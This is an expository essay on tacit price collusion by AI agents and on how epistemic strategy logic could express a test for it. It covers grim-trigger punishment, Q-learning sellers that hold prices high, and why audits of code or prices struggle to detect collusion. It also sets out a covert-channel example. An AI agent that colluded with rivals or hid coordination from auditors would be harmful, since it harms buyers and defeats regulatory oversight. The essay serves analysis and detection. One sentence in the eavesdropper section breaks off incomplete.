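# Knowledge of partners' strategies as a test for tacit collusion among AI agents

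## Tacit collusion and why knowledge of a rival's strategy might reveal it

Tacit collusion is conduct by which competing sellers keep prices high without communicating an agreement to do so. Economists first studied it among human managers, but many sellers now leave pricing to software agents, which raises the question of whether these agents collude too. Suppose two pricing agents, working for rival shops, hold the same high price for a year. Each might keep its price up because the other would answer a cut with a cut, or each might have found independently that the high price earns the most, given its costs and customers. The prices would look the same in both cases, but the agents would differ in how they would respond if the other behaved differently. A colluding agent seems to need some knowledge of the other's responses that an independent agent does not. Whether such knowledge could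 serve as a test for collusion is first a question for logic and game theory, and then one for evidence from markets.

### Collusion with and without talk

Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* (2025) opens with two widget merchants who meet in a tavern and discuss raising their prices together, but decide not to risk it. Had they gone ahead, that would have been explicit collusion, an agreement in words to stop competing. Pricing agents can collude without talking. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for deploying AI agents across organisations, distinguishes the two kinds of collusion by communication. Explicit colluders discuss their strategy openly, while tacit colluders adapt only to what they see one another do, until each "individually determines that competing aggressively is suboptimal". An honest competitor might determine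 the same thing, so a definition of tacit collusion has to explain why competing aggressively is suboptimal.

Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2003), in *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, a report for the European Commission, distinguish tacit collusion from "individual rivalry". Under tacit collusion, firms keep prices high because they expect retaliation against anyone who cuts them. Under individual rivalry, also called independent optimisation, prices may also be high, but only because each firm maximises its own profit given market conditions, without rewarding or punishing the others' conduct. Independent optimisation can even make prices move together. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) gives the example of hotels in a business district, which all know that demand is higher during the week and so may all charge more on a Tuesday without colluding.

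*Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents* (Harrington, 2019) defines collusion as firms' use of strategies that reward a firm for keeping to a high price and punish it for departing from that price. High prices alone are not enough to show collusion. In Harrington's example, firms that lobby the government for a price floor end up charging more than competition would allow, but they have not colluded. A strategy here is a complete rule that gives an agent's action in every situation it can observe, including situations that never arise. Two agents can therefore act the same way every day and still have different strategies, because they would act differently in a situation that never arises.

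### Two sellers and two prices

A market with two sellers makes this precise. In every period, each seller chooses High or Low without first seeing the other's choice. The table gives their profits, with seller 1's listed first.

| | Seller 2 charges High | Seller 2 charges Low |
|---|---|---|
| Seller 1 charges High | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Seller 1 charges Low | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A best response is a strategy that earns an agent the most, given the strategies of the others. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies in which each is a best response to the rest, so no agent gains by changing its strategy alone. If the sellers meet only once, they face a Prisoner's Dilemma. Low is the best response both to High (earning 5 rather than 3) and to Low (1 rather than 0). In the only equilibrium, both charge Low and earn 1, although each would earn 3 if both charged High. High is therefore a supracompetitive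 price, meaning a price above the market's one-shot equilibrium price.

Now let the sellers meet in every period, with no last one. Each weighs the future by a discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1: a profit of 1 in the next period is worth δ today. Many strategies become available, and four that look only at last period's prices will do for most purposes:

- Always High charges High whatever has happened.
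- Always Low charges Low whatever has happened.
- Grim starts High and stays there until anyone goes Low, then charges Low for good.
- Copy-the-rival starts High and afterwards charges whatever the rival charged last period.

Grim needs only last period's prices, because once it has gone Low, its own Low price is among them, which is enough to keep it Low.

Suppose both sellers use grim. A seller that goes along earns 3 in every period, which is worth

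3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ).

A seller that undercuts earns 5 at once. From the next period on its rival charges Low for ever, and the best it can then do is to charge Low too and earn 1. That is worth

5 + δ + δ² + … = 5 + δ/(1 − δ).

Staying High is at least as good as undercutting when 3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Multiplying by 1 − δ gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, or δ ≥ 1/2. The calculation is the same in every later period, so a seller that does not gain by undercutting today would not gain by undercutting later.

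It must also be in the sellers' interest to carry out the threat, which Ivaldi and colleagues treat as a separate condition from retaliation costing the deviator enough. Grim meets this condition because Low is the best response to a rival that will always charge Low. Copy-the-rival ends the punishment sooner and so requires more patience. Against it, a seller can undercut once for 5, return to High and earn 0 while the rival copies the earlier cut, then earn 3 each period from then on. Staying High over those first two periods is worth 3 + 3δ, which is at least 5 only if δ is at least 2/3.

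A threshold of one half is not very demanding. Ivaldi and colleagues reach the same figure for two firms that sell an identical product, where a firm that undercuts doubles its profit for one period and earns nothing afterwards. They calculate that one half corresponds to an interest rate of 100% per period. An agent that reprices daily meets that threshold at any ordinary interest rate. More rivals make collusion harder to sustain, since the threshold for n firms is 1 − 1/n, or two thirds for three firms. But meeting the threshold means only that collusion can last once it exists. Always Low against always Low is also an equilibrium at every value of δ, and Ivaldi and colleagues admit that theory offers little help in predicting which equilibrium an industry will settle on.

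Grim against grim also fits the stricter definitions of collusion. *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (2026) counts a combination of strategies as collusive if it consists of a main path of play and a punishment path for each player who leaves it, and if the main path leaves some third party worse off than the one-shot equilibrium would. Here the main path is High forever, the punishment is Low forever, and the third party is the buyers.

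Tacit collusion is hard for an onlooker to identify from prices because many other behaviours produce the same ones. If each seller uses always High, grim or copy-the-rival, both charge High in every period. Yet two always-High sellers are not deterring anyone, and neither is optimising, since either could switch to Low and collect 5 in every period without the other responding.

An onlooker who cannot see the profits must also consider that two sellers may both charge High without colluding. Suppose customers are so loyal that when one seller undercuts the other, each earns 2. High is then the best response to either price, so two sellers who charge it are optimising independently. In that market, High is the one-shot equilibrium price and is not supracompetitive.

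Tacit collusion would be easier to identify for someone who could experiment on the agents. *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets* (2026) uses three criteria for it: the others punish a deviation, short-sighted agents could not sustain the arrangement, and deviating raises short-term profit. Grim against grim meets all three when the sellers are patient. Two always-High sellers in the original market do not punish deviations, and in the market with loyal customers, deviating does not raise profit even for one period. To test for punishment, the paper switches one trained agent to a strategy that pursues its own short-term profit and observes how the others react. Most regulators cannot do this in a working market.

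### What a seller would have to know

A seller playing grim charges High and earns 3 today, though it could earn 5 by charging Low, because its rival would respond to Low by going Low too. If the rival's strategy were not like this, charging High would be a mistake. Harrington argues on these grounds that adopting a collusive strategy is in a firm's interest only when it believes the others have adopted one, and so "there must be some mutual understanding among firms". *Signaling and tacit collusion in an infinitely repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Harrington and Zhao, 2012) starts from a related condition. Two patient players can cooperate by playing grim if their patience is common knowledge, which means that both know it, both know that both know it, and so on.

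An independent optimiser seems to need to know much less about its rival. In the two-price market it can charge Low without predicting what its rival will do, because Low earns more today whatever the rival charges. In more complex markets it may have to predict the rival's price, but not how that price would change in response to its own. The idea of a knowledge test is therefore to look for agents whose conduct makes sense only if they know how their rival would react.

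"Know" needs a definition that applies to software. *Epistemic Logic* (2019), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the standard one, which the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka worked out in 1962. An agent knows a statement if the statement is true in every situation compatible with the agent's information. In the entry's example, Zoe can hear a yard but not see it. A hen in the yard would always cluck, and a dog would never bark. If there is a hen and no dog, Zoe cannot tell whether the hen is alone or with a dog. She knows there is a hen, because that is true in both situations, but she does not know that there is no dog.

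A seller in Zoe's place uses grim, has seen only High prices, and knows that its rival uses one of the four strategies. It can rule out always Low. It knows that if it stays High, the rival will charge High next period, because this is true under each of the three remaining strategies. It does not know that the rival would answer an undercut with a Low price, because an always-High rival would not. If it learned that the rival uses grim, it would know that undercutting would bring retaliation. *An Epistemic Strategy Logic* (Huang and van der Meyden, 2014) presents a formal language for statements about what agents would know if they knew the strategies that others are using.

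This definition doesn't require a mind. A table that assigns a price to each pair of last period's prices can "know" things in this sense, as long as we can say which situations its inputs don't distinguish. The definition therefore avoids a doubt that Harrington takes from the philosopher John Searle about whether a computer program can understand anything, and so whether two programs could ever have a mutual understanding. It also makes "know" weaker than it sounds, because an agent may know of a threat in this sense without using that knowledge.

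A well-known result in game theory poses a more serious problem for the intuition. Aumann and Brandenburger (1995), in *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium*, observe that if all players are rational, know their own payoffs and know one another's strategy choices, then those choices form a Nash equilibrium. Two patient grim sellers can meet these conditions, and so can two always-Low sellers. Knowing the rival's strategy is therefore as compatible with competition as with collusion, and only the content of that knowledge (that the rival would punish, or that it would not react at all) could distinguish the two. The converse of the result does not hold either, since players can reach an equilibrium "by accident", in the paper's words, while knowing very little.

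Learning algorithms can keep prices high without the knowledge that is supposed to sustain them. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, trained 1,024 pairs of simulated sellers by Q-learning, a trial-and-error method that keeps a running estimate of how well each price does in each situation. Prices settled on average about two thirds of the way from the competitive to the monopoly level. When one seller was forced to undercut for a single period, its rival also cut its price, and the undercut was unprofitable in 92% of pairs, which looks like grim's logic. But when they froze each seller's strategy and computed the best possible reply to it, that reply raised profits by 17.5% on average, and in all but one of the pairs at least one seller could have gained by switching. The high prices lasted because neither program had tried the profitable deviation.

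This is awkward for a knowledge test. A patient seller that plays grim has every reason to carry on when it learns that its rival plays grim too. But in nearly every pair of these sellers, at least one would change its behaviour if it knew its partner's strategy and optimised against it. Whether the pairs were colluding depends on the definition. Each seller's price responded to the other's, which is enough under a broad definition. Under Harrington's definition they are a doubtful case, because the punishment they appear to carry out fails to deter.

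### From an intuition to a test

A test based on this intuition would need a formula that states precisely who knows what and that is true of colluding agents but false of competing ones. Someone would also have to be able to check the formula from what they can observe.

The first two requirements are familiar from the law and economics of pricing software. Harrington's ideal is a class of prohibited algorithms that catches a collusive algorithm with probability 1 and a competitive one with probability 0. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (2025) defines a false positive as a competitive algorithm that fails the audit, and a false negative as an algorithm that passes although it enables supracompetitive prices. The two standards differ slightly because Harrington's depends on the algorithm's strategy and the other depends on the price. If the Q-learning sellers passed, they would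 therefore be false negatives under the second standard, but perhaps not under the first.

The obvious formula, "seller 1 knows that if it charges Low now, seller 2 will charge Low next period", fails even in the two-price market. If seller 1 knows which strategy seller 2 uses, the formula is true when seller 2 uses grim, but it is also true when seller 2 uses always Low, because seller 2 will then charge Low next period whatever seller 1 does. A better formula would have to add that seller 2 would otherwise have charged High.

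Harrington is fairly hopeful that a pricing program's strategy can be checked. A manager's strategy is hidden in the manager's head, whereas a program's pricing rule is in its code and so is "in principle, observable". This is clearly right in the two-price market, where a rule that looks only at last period's prices has four entries, one for each pair of prices, and anyone with access can read them. Hartline and colleagues doubt that it carries over to the software that firms use, because the code of a deep neural network reveals little about its behaviour, and trial inputs cover only a small part of the inputs a pricing program will receive in use. Reading the developer's instructions would not help either. *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (2026) points out that when Q-learning programs arrive at a reward-punishment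 scheme, nobody has written the scheme into them.

An observer without access to the sellers' programs can only observe their conduct, and may not know their costs or the demand they face. Harrington describes two firms, where one raises its price and the other regularly follows. A rise in a shared cost would explain this, but so would an invitation to collude that the second firm accepts. Steady prices are even harder to interpret. If both sellers choose High for a thousand periods, each could be using always High, grim or copy-the-rival, and another thousand periods of High would not help the observer tell which.

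## How epistemic strategy logic represents knowledge of another agent's strategy

A seller that has seen only High prices cannot tell a grim rival from one that always charges High, unless someone tells it the rival's strategy. Stating exactly what the seller would know once told requires a language with a name for "the strategy the rival is using", and models that contain something for this name to refer to. Huang and van der Meyden provide both by adding strategies to a standard way of modelling knowledge over time. Their examples come from computer security and game theory, but their definitions also fit the two-price market, which is small enough to check by hand.

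### The environment and its strategies

Halpern and O'Neill (2018) describe the standard model in *Secrecy in Multiagent Systems*. At each moment, every agent has a local state, which contains all the information available to it. A global state consists of the agents' local states and the state of the environment, which covers everything else that matters. A run is a complete history of the system, with a global state at each time 0, 1, 2 and so on. A point (r, m) is a run r together with a time m. An agent knows a statement at a point if the statement is true at every point where the agent has the same local state. This is Hintikka's definition with points in place of situations.

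The runs have to come from somewhere, and Huang and van der Meyden generate them from an environment, which has six parts:

- a set of states;
- a choice of which states are initial;
- a set of actions for each agent;
- a transition relation, which fixes the states that can follow when all the agents act at once;
- an observation function O_i for each agent i, which gives what i sees in each state;
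- a list of the basic statements that are true in each state, such as "seller 2 has just charged Low".

The two-price market needs only five states. One is the start, before either seller has set a price. The other four, HH, HL, LH and LL, record the last prices of seller 1 and seller 2, in that order. Each seller's actions are High and Low, and every transition leads to the state that records the prices just chosen. If prices are public, each seller observes the whole state.

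A strategy assigns to each state the action, or set of actions, that an agent may take there. It is deterministic if it allows exactly one action in every state. It is uniform if it allows the same actions in any two states that look the same to the agent: if O_i(s) = O_i(t), then α_i(s) = α_i(t), where α_i is agent i's strategy. Requiring uniformity prevents agents in the model from acting on information they do not have.

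With public prices, every strategy in the market is uniform, and each seller has 2⁵ = 32 deterministic ones, including the four from the previous section. If each seller sees only its own past price, seller 1 cannot tell HH from HL. Grim requires it to charge High in HH and Low in HL, so grim is no longer uniform, and neither is copy-the-rival, for the same reason. In this model, a seller that cannot see its rival's price cannot punish an undercut, so the observation functions already limit how the sellers could collude.

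### Strategy space

The next step is to choose Σ, the set of joint strategies that the modeller treats as possible. (A joint strategy gives one strategy to each agent.) From the environment and Σ, Huang and van der Meyden build what they call the strategy space. Its global states contain the state of the environment and every agent's local state, as before, but also every agent's strategy. The name σ(i) refers to the component that holds agent i's strategy, just as the name i refers to the component that holds its local state. A run of the strategy space has to meet four conditions:

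1. It begins in an initial state of the environment, with a joint strategy from Σ.
2. Each agent's local state is always its observation of the environment's current state.
3. The environment moves from each state to one that can follow when every agent takes an action its strategy allows.
4. No agent's strategy changes during the run.

Let Σ contain all sixteen pairs of the strategies always High, always Low, grim and copy-the-rival. These strategies are deterministic and the market has a single initial state, so each pair produces one run. In the nine runs where neither seller uses always Low, both charge High in every period. The environment passes through the same states in all nine, and only the strategy components differ, so the prices don't show which of the nine pairs the sellers are using.

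Most earlier logics of strategy have no component that represents the strategy an agent is using. In alternating-time temporal logic (ATL), the characteristic statement ⟨⟨G⟩⟩φ means that the group of agents G has some strategy that guarantees φ, whatever the others do. To evaluate it at a state, we look for a suitable strategy, generate the paths consistent with it and check φ on them. Strategies are used only to generate paths, and a path does not record which strategy generated it. Adding knowledge to ATL, as alternating temporal epistemic logic (ATEL) does, leaves this unchanged, because an agent's knowledge in ATEL still ranges over states of the environment, which do not include the strategy another agent is using.

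This is a serious gap for a test of collusion, because whether sellers are colluding depends on the strategies they are using, and ATEL can only describe the strategies available to them. For example, we can state in ATEL that seller 2 is able to answer an undercut with a Low price, and that seller 1 knows this. But every seller in the two-price market is able to do that, including one that always charges High.

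Huang and van der Meyden credit Halpern and O'Neill with putting strategies into runs in earlier work on secrecy. Huang and van der Meyden added a way to refer to those strategies, first in *A Temporal Logic of Strategic Knowledge* (2014), which uses an extra "strategic" agent, σ(i), that takes no actions and whose local state is the strategy of agent i. This lets the ordinary operators for group knowledge take strategies into account without any change to their definitions.

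### What an agent knows and what it could deduce

The main operator is D_G, where G is a set of names. D_G φ is true at a point if φ is true at every point that agrees with it on all the components named in G. When G contains only ordinary agents, this is distributed knowledge, or what the agents could deduce by pooling their information. When G also contains strategies, Huang and van der Meyden suggest reading D_G φ as "φ is deducible from the information in G". K_i is short for D_{i}, with agent i alone in the group. If G is empty, no component has to agree, so D_∅ φ means φ is true at every point of the model, and ¬D_∅¬φ means it is true at some point.

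Suppose that both sellers use grim, that Σ contains the sixteen pairs, and that the market is at its start. What seller 1 can deduce about the first period's prices depends on what G contains:

| Operator | Information in G | What follows about the first prices |
|---|---|---|
| K_1 | Seller 1's observation | Nothing: each seller may charge High or Low |
| D_{1,σ(1)} | Its observation and its own strategy | Seller 1 will charge High; seller 2 may charge either |
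| D_{1,σ(1),σ(2)} | Its observation and both strategies | Both will charge High |

With both strategies in G, seller 1 can also deduce every later price, because a single run remains.

In the row for K_1, the seller does not know its own strategy, because plain K_1 covers only its local state and the strategy is not part of that state. Huang and van der Meyden use D_{i,σ(i)} for what an agent knows when it takes its own strategy into account. *Knowledge and Common Knowledge of Strategies* (Sierra Miranda and Studer, 2025) instead assumes that every agent knows its own strategy, and lets the modeller specify which agents know which other agents' strategies.

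The new logic does not lose ATL's statements about ability. With e as the name of the environment, ⟨⟨G⟩⟩φ becomes

¬K_e ¬D_{{e} ∪ σ(G)} φ.

The outer part, ¬K_e¬, means that there is some point with the same state of the environment but possibly different strategies. The inner part requires that, at that point, φ follows from the state and the strategies of G alone, whatever strategies the other agents use. Huang and van der Meyden prove this translation correct under mild conditions on the set of strategies.

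Statements with D_G are hypothetical. D_{1,σ(2)} φ can be true even though seller 1 has no idea what its rival's strategy is, because it concerns only what would follow from that strategy together with seller 1's observation. To state that an agent already knows a strategy, the logic needs two more constructs, both of which use a variable x that names a global state:

- ∃x φ is true at a point if φ is true there for some choice of x from the global states that occur in the model.
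- e_i(x) is true at a point if component i is the same there as it is in x. Here i can be an agent, the environment or a strategy name such as σ(j).

"Agent i knows agent j's strategy" then becomes

∃x (e_{σ(j)}(x) ∧ K_i e_{σ(j)}(x)).

The part before ∧ picks out a global state x in which j has the strategy it is actually using. The part after it requires j to have that same strategy at every point that i considers possible. (Huang and van der Meyden print σ(i) in this formula, but their explanation of it refers to the strategy of agent j, so σ(j) is clearly what they mean.)

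In the market with sixteen pairs, the formula is false after both sellers have charged High, since seller 1 still considers three strategies for its rival possible. The formula is true after HL, where seller 1 has charged High and seller 2 Low. In the sixteen runs, HL occurs only when seller 2 uses always Low, so seller 1 can identify the strategy from a single pair of prices. This depends on how few strategies Σ contains. If Σ contained all 32 for each seller, many of them would charge Low at the start and differ afterwards, and seller 1 would not know after HL which of these it faced.

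A separate logic from the same year, also called epistemic strategy logic, would not work here. *Reasoning about Knowledge and Strategies* (Belardinelli, 2014) adds K_i to an existing logic that quantifies over strategies. To evaluate K_i, we consider the other states that look the same to i but keep every agent's strategy fixed. An agent therefore always reasons as if it knew all the others' strategies, and the logic cannot directly express that a seller does not know its rival's strategy.

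Belardinelli's example is still useful for distinguishing two senses of "knowing a strategy". Player A secretly picks 0 or 1, then player B picks 0 or 1, and B wins if the numbers differ. B knows that some choice would win, which philosophers call knowledge *de dicto*, but she doesn't know which one, which would be knowledge *de re*. Similarly, a seller could know that its rival has some punishing strategy without knowing whether it is, for instance, grim or copy-the-rival. The formula for knowing the rival's strategy would then be false, even though the seller knows enough to be deterred.

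### An eavesdropper and an encrypter

Being told a strategy can greatly change what an agent learns from the same observation. Huang and van der Meyden show this with an example adapted from the security researchers Wittbold and Johnson. A sender has to get a secret bit s, which is 0 or 1, to a receiver over a channel that an eavesdropper can read. An encrypter sees s and a key bit k, which the receiver also has. The encrypter can put on the channel either the exclusive-or of s and k, which is 0 if the two bits are equal and 1 if they differ, or the exclusive-or of s and the opposite of k. The eavesdropper sees only the channel.

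An honest encrypter always combines the secret with k. A corrupt one uses k when k is 0 and the opposite of k when k is 1, so it always combines the secret with 0, which leaves the secret unchanged.

| Secret s | Key k | Channel if the encrypter is honest | Channel if it is corrupt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Both strategies are uniform, because the encrypter sees the key. Huang and van der Meyden then consider three choices of Σ.

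If Σ contains only the honest strategy, the eavesdropper never learns anything about the secret (Proposition 1), because when it sees a 1, the secret could be 1 with key 0 or 0 with key 1. The receiver has the key, so it can work out the secret. If Σ contains only the corrupt strategy, the receiver and the eavesdropper both learn the secret, since they can read it from the channel (Proposition 2).

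Now let Σ contain every uniform strategy (Proposition 3). The eavesdropper again learns nothing, and this is true even in runs where the encrypter is corrupt and the secret is there on the channel. For all the eavesdropper knows, the encrypter is honest and the bit is scrambled. But in those runs it would learn the secret if it also knew the encrypter's strategy. Write Lo for the eavesdropper, HS for the sender and Cr for the encrypter. Then

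∃x K_Lo e_HS(x)

("the eavesdropper knows the sender's secret") is false at every point of the model, while

∃x D_{Lo,σ(Cr)} e_HS(x)

As soon as a corrupt encrypter has sent its bit, the secret can be deduced from what the eavesdropper sees and the encrypter's strategy. Huang and van der Meyden suggest that an attacker might know the encrypter's strategy because it planted the encrypter as a virus.

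Knowing another agent's strategy does not always help. By Proposition 1, an eavesdropper is no better off for learning that the encrypter is honest. Such knowledge is not a sign of wrongdoing either, because the legitimate receiver also needs it to decode the message. When Σ contains every uniform strategy, a receiver that has key 1 and sees a 1 cannot tell whether the secret is 0 and the encrypter honest, or the secret is 1 and the encrypter corrupt.

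Wittbold and Johnson used a similar example to argue for a stricter definition of security. *The Complexity of Synchronous Notions of Information Flow Security* (Cassez, van der Meyden and Zhang, 2014) restates it for two agents, High and Low, where Low must not find out what High does. The system picks a bit and shows it to High, High picks a bit of its own, and Low sees only the exclusive-or of the two. Either result is possible whichever bit High picks, so Low cannot deduce High's choice, and the system is secure by an older definition. But High sees the system's bit before choosing, so it can set the exclusive-or to 0 or 1. If Low knows that High is doing this, High can send Low a message of any length.

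The stricter definition, nondeducibility on strategies, closes this loophole. It requires that the set of things Low might see be the same under every strategy High could use. In epistemic strategy logic the condition is

D_∅ ∀x ¬K_Lo ¬e_{σ(Hi)}(x),

where Hi is High and ∀x means "for every global state x". In words, nothing that Low ever sees allows it to exclude any of High's strategies. The system with the two bits fails the condition. If High's strategy is always to produce a 0, Low can never see a 1, so seeing a 1 rules that strategy out.

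### A merchant who helps an attacker

Huang and van der Meyden also give an example that involves collusion, although not over prices. A customer pays a web merchant by card through a payment processor. To protect the customer, the processor is supposed to overwrite the card number with a random one afterwards. An attacker can exploit a flaw in the processor's software to copy whatever number is stored there. The attacker cannot tell whether that number is the real one or the random replacement, so even if it has copied the real one, it does not know anything about the customer's card.

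The design has a weakness, however, because the processor overwrites the real number only when the merchant acknowledges that the bank has paid. If the merchant is slow to respond, the processor tells the customer that the transaction is complete, to avoid a wait, but doesn't overwrite the number. A merchant who colludes with the attacker can agree never to send the acknowledgement, so the attacker knows that the number it finds is real.

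To express what the attacker can deduce, let A be the attacker, M the merchant and cc the customer's card number. The statement cc ≠ x means that the card number is not x, so an attacker that can deduce it for even one possible number x has learned something. Three versions differ only in the information in G:

- D_{A,σ(A)}(cc ≠ x): the attacker uses its observations and its own strategy. It needs its own strategy in order to distinguish values it copied from values it wrote itself.
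- D_{A,σ(A),σ(M)}(cc ≠ x): the attacker also knows the merchant's strategy.
- D_{A,σ(A),σ(M),M}(cc ≠ x): the merchant also shares what it observes.

Adding σ(M) differs from adding M because σ(M) is the merchant's plan for every situation, whereas M is what the merchant sees in its current situation. If the plan is never to acknowledge a payment, the attacker needs only the plan. If the plan is to withhold acknowledgement only on large orders, knowing it does not help the attacker with a particular number until the attacker also learns the size of the order, which the merchant would have to communicate. Partners who know one another's strategies can therefore do without some communication, but not all of it.

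The merchant in this story has agreed to help, which makes the collusion explicit, but the formulas do not represent the agreement. D_{A,σ(A),σ(M)}(cc ≠ x) would also be true if a bug prevented the merchant's software from sending acknowledgements and the attacker had read about the bug. The logic represents what the attacker gains from knowing the merchant's strategy, but not how the attacker learned it. This is partly an advantage for analyzing tacit collusion, which involves no agreement. But it also means that the formulas cannot distinguish an attacker who conspired with the merchant from one who learned the merchant's strategy some other way.

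In a footnote, Huang and van der Meyden mention another way to represent collusion. So far, uniformity has applied to each agent separately, so that each acts only on what it sees. They call a group's strategy globally uniform if, whenever two states look the same to every member, every member acts the same way in both. This allows one member to act on what another has seen, and they describe it as suited to agents that "share information to collude on their choice of move". They do not develop the idea, but it suggests a different test. Two sellers might each see only the demand from their own customers. If seller 1's price changes whenever seller 2's demand does, while everything seller 1 can observe stays the same, then seller 1 must be getting information from somewhere. That would be evidence of communication, which tacit colluders do not need.

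### Which combinations of strategies are possible

Agents' knowledge in this logic depends heavily on Σ, which need not contain every combination of the individual strategies. Huang and van der Meyden give an example from distributed computing, where engineers often assume that at most k agents depart from a designated correct strategy. Suppose that at most one of three sellers has changed from a vendor's standard pricing strategy. A seller that has changed its own strategy and takes this into account can deduce that the other two still use the standard one.

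An extreme case arises when two sellers run the same model, with the same instructions, and so always have the same strategy. Σ then contains only matched pairs. With our four strategies, there are four of these instead of sixteen pairs. At the start of the market, plain K_1 tells seller 1 only that the two prices will be equal, because all four pairs are still possible. But once it takes its own strategy into account, it knows its rival's as well:

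∃x (e_{σ(2)}(x) ∧ D_{1,σ(1)} e_{σ(2)}(x))

is true at every point. The seller needs no message from its rival for this, and no history of prices either. D_{1,σ(1)} and D_{1,σ(1),σ(2)} now coincide, so the distinction that seemed so important in the case of the eavesdropper disappears.

A modeller should be careful about using only matched pairs, because whatever is true throughout Σ is common knowledge among the agents. Huang and van der Meyden point this out for a Σ with a single joint strategy, but it also holds when Σ contains only matched pairs. If we leave out the mixed pairs, we assume that the sellers run the same model and that both know they do. If seller 1 has no information about its rival's software, the mixed pairs belong in Σ even if the two programs happen to be identical. They also belong there if different instructions could lead the same model to adopt different strategies.

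The other reason is that leaving out combinations changes what counts as an equilibrium. Huang and van der Meyden express the idea of a best response, for a game that two players play once, as follows:

BR_i(v) = U_i(v) ∧ K_{σ(−i)} ⋀_{v′} (U_i(v′) ⇒ v′ ≤ v).

Here U_i(v) means that player i's payoff will be v, −i is the other player, and ⋀_{v′} means "for every possible payoff v′". The formula is true if i gets v, and gets no more than v at any point where the other player has the same strategy. The operator K_{σ(−i)} expresses what can be known from the other player's strategy alone, so it ranges over everything i might do in reply.

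In a single period of the two-price market, each seller earns 3 when both charge High. If Σ contains all four combinations of prices, High is not a best response, because seller 1 earns 5 at the point where it charges Low and the rival charges High. If Σ contains only the points where both sellers charge the same price, the formula is true of both sellers when they charge High, and charging High is wrongly classified as an equilibrium of a Prisoner's Dilemma. Undercutting would still earn 5, but the modeller has left it out of Σ. Any test of how a seller would respond to a deviation therefore needs a Σ that includes deviations.

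### What the logic assumes about agents

Strategies never change during a run, but learning programs revise their pricing rules as they go. We can model such a program by including its stored estimates in the state of the environment and treating its learning rule, which stays the same, as its strategy. A seller that knows its rival's strategy then knows how the rival learns, but it may not know how the rival would respond to an undercut today unless it also knows the rival's current estimates. The alternative is to stop the learning and treat the resulting pricing rule as the strategy, as Lopes de Moraes and De Losso did with their Q-learning sellers.

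An agent's knowledge depends only on its current observation. A seller that observes only last period's prices does not remember earlier ones or know how many periods have passed. After LL, it cannot tell whether its rival has always charged Low or switched to Low only last period. This restriction matters little for the four strategies above, which depend on nothing earlier than last period's prices. It matters more for a seller trying to identify its rival's strategy from a long history. Huang and van der Meyden note that agents with full memory are easy to define and would suit the attacker in the card example better, but they leave such agents out because full memory makes automatic checking much harder.

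Agents also know every logical consequence of what they know, a property called logical omniscience. If φ is true at every point an agent considers possible and ψ follows from φ, then ψ is also true at all those points, so the agent knows ψ. This is harmless when the rival's strategy is a pricing rule with five entries. But if the strategy is a large neural network, a seller that has a copy of the network "knows", in the sense of D_{1,σ(1),σ(2)}, how the rival would respond in every situation, even though in practice it would have to run the copy on each situation to find out. Halpern and O'Neill suggest that more computational notions of knowledge may be appropriate for agents with limited resources.

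The logic also has no degrees of certainty. A seller may have overwhelming evidence that its rival uses grim, but it does not know this as long as some other strategy in Σ fits what it sees. Halpern and O'Neill consider this all-or-nothing notion too weak for practical questions of secrecy, and extend their own definitions with probabilities. In pricing, adding one far-fetched strategy to Σ can remove a seller's knowledge of its rival's strategy without changing how either seller behaves.

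Being "aware of" a strategy means less here than in ordinary speech. *An Epistemic Strategy Logic (Extended Abstract)* (Huang and van der Meyden, 2014) describes the logic as a way to express what an agent knows, supposing it is "aware" of the others' strategies. Formally, this means adding σ(j) to G. The agent does not have to attend to the information or use it. Adding σ(2) to G changes what seller 1 can deduce, but leaves seller 1's own strategy, and therefore its prices, unchanged. The logic thus describes a seller that learns its rival's strategy and carries on as before, even if, like many of the Q-learning sellers, it would earn more by switching strategies.

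## Who knows whose strategy, to what depth, and whether a computer can check it

A seller can know its rival's strategy without the rival being aware of it, and the formula for knowing a strategy doesn't specify whether the rival is aware. Logicians long assumed either that agents know nobody's strategy or that they know everybody's. Newer logics allow for the cases in between. The choice among these assumptions also affects whether a computer can check the resulting statements at all.

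### Nobody's strategy or everybody's

Maubert and Murano (2018), in *Reasoning about Knowledge and Strategies under Hierarchical Information*, call the two assumptions the uninformed and the informed semantics. Both define knowledge over histories, where a history is the sequence of states the system has passed through so far. In the uninformed semantics, an agent knows φ if φ is true in every history that looks the same to it as the actual one. In the informed semantics, the agent first rules out any history in which someone has departed from their actual strategy, and it knows more because fewer histories remain.

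Suppose seller 2 sets its price in secret, and seller 1 remembers only its own prices. If seller 2's strategy is always Low, an informed seller 1 knows that its rival charged Low last period, and an uninformed one does not. If prices are public, even an uninformed seller 1 knows last period's price, so an informed one knows more only about future prices.

Maubert and Murano consider both assumptions reasonable. Players who collaborate may share their strategies, whereas the parts of a distributed computer system often receive only their own. Competing sellers seem to belong with the second group. Under the uninformed semantics, however, an agent does not know even its own strategy, so it cannot rule out histories in which it departed from that strategy. An agent with perfect recall, which remembers everything it has observed, can rule them out if it also remembers its own actions and never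 changes its strategy.

### Two hidden coins

Belardinelli, Knight and colleagues (2021), in *Reasoning About Agents That May Know Other Agents' Strategies*, let the modeller decide the matter agent by agent. Their logic gives each agent a a set A_a of the agents whose strategies a knows. If every A_a is empty, we have the uninformed semantics, and if every A_a contains all the agents, the informed one. To find out whether a knows φ, we check φ while varying two things:

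- the history, which must look the same to a, and in which the agents in A_a must have followed their actual strategies;
- the joint strategy, which must give the agents in A_a the strategies they actually have.

Their example is matching pennies. Player 1 lays down a coin, heads or tails up, and then player 2 does the same. Each sees only her own coin. The table shows whether player 1 always knows if the coins match, whatever strategies the two use.

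| Player 1 knows the strategy of | Before play, knows whether the coins will match | After play, knows whether they match |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | No | No |
| Player 2 only | No | Yes |
| Both players | Yes | Yes |
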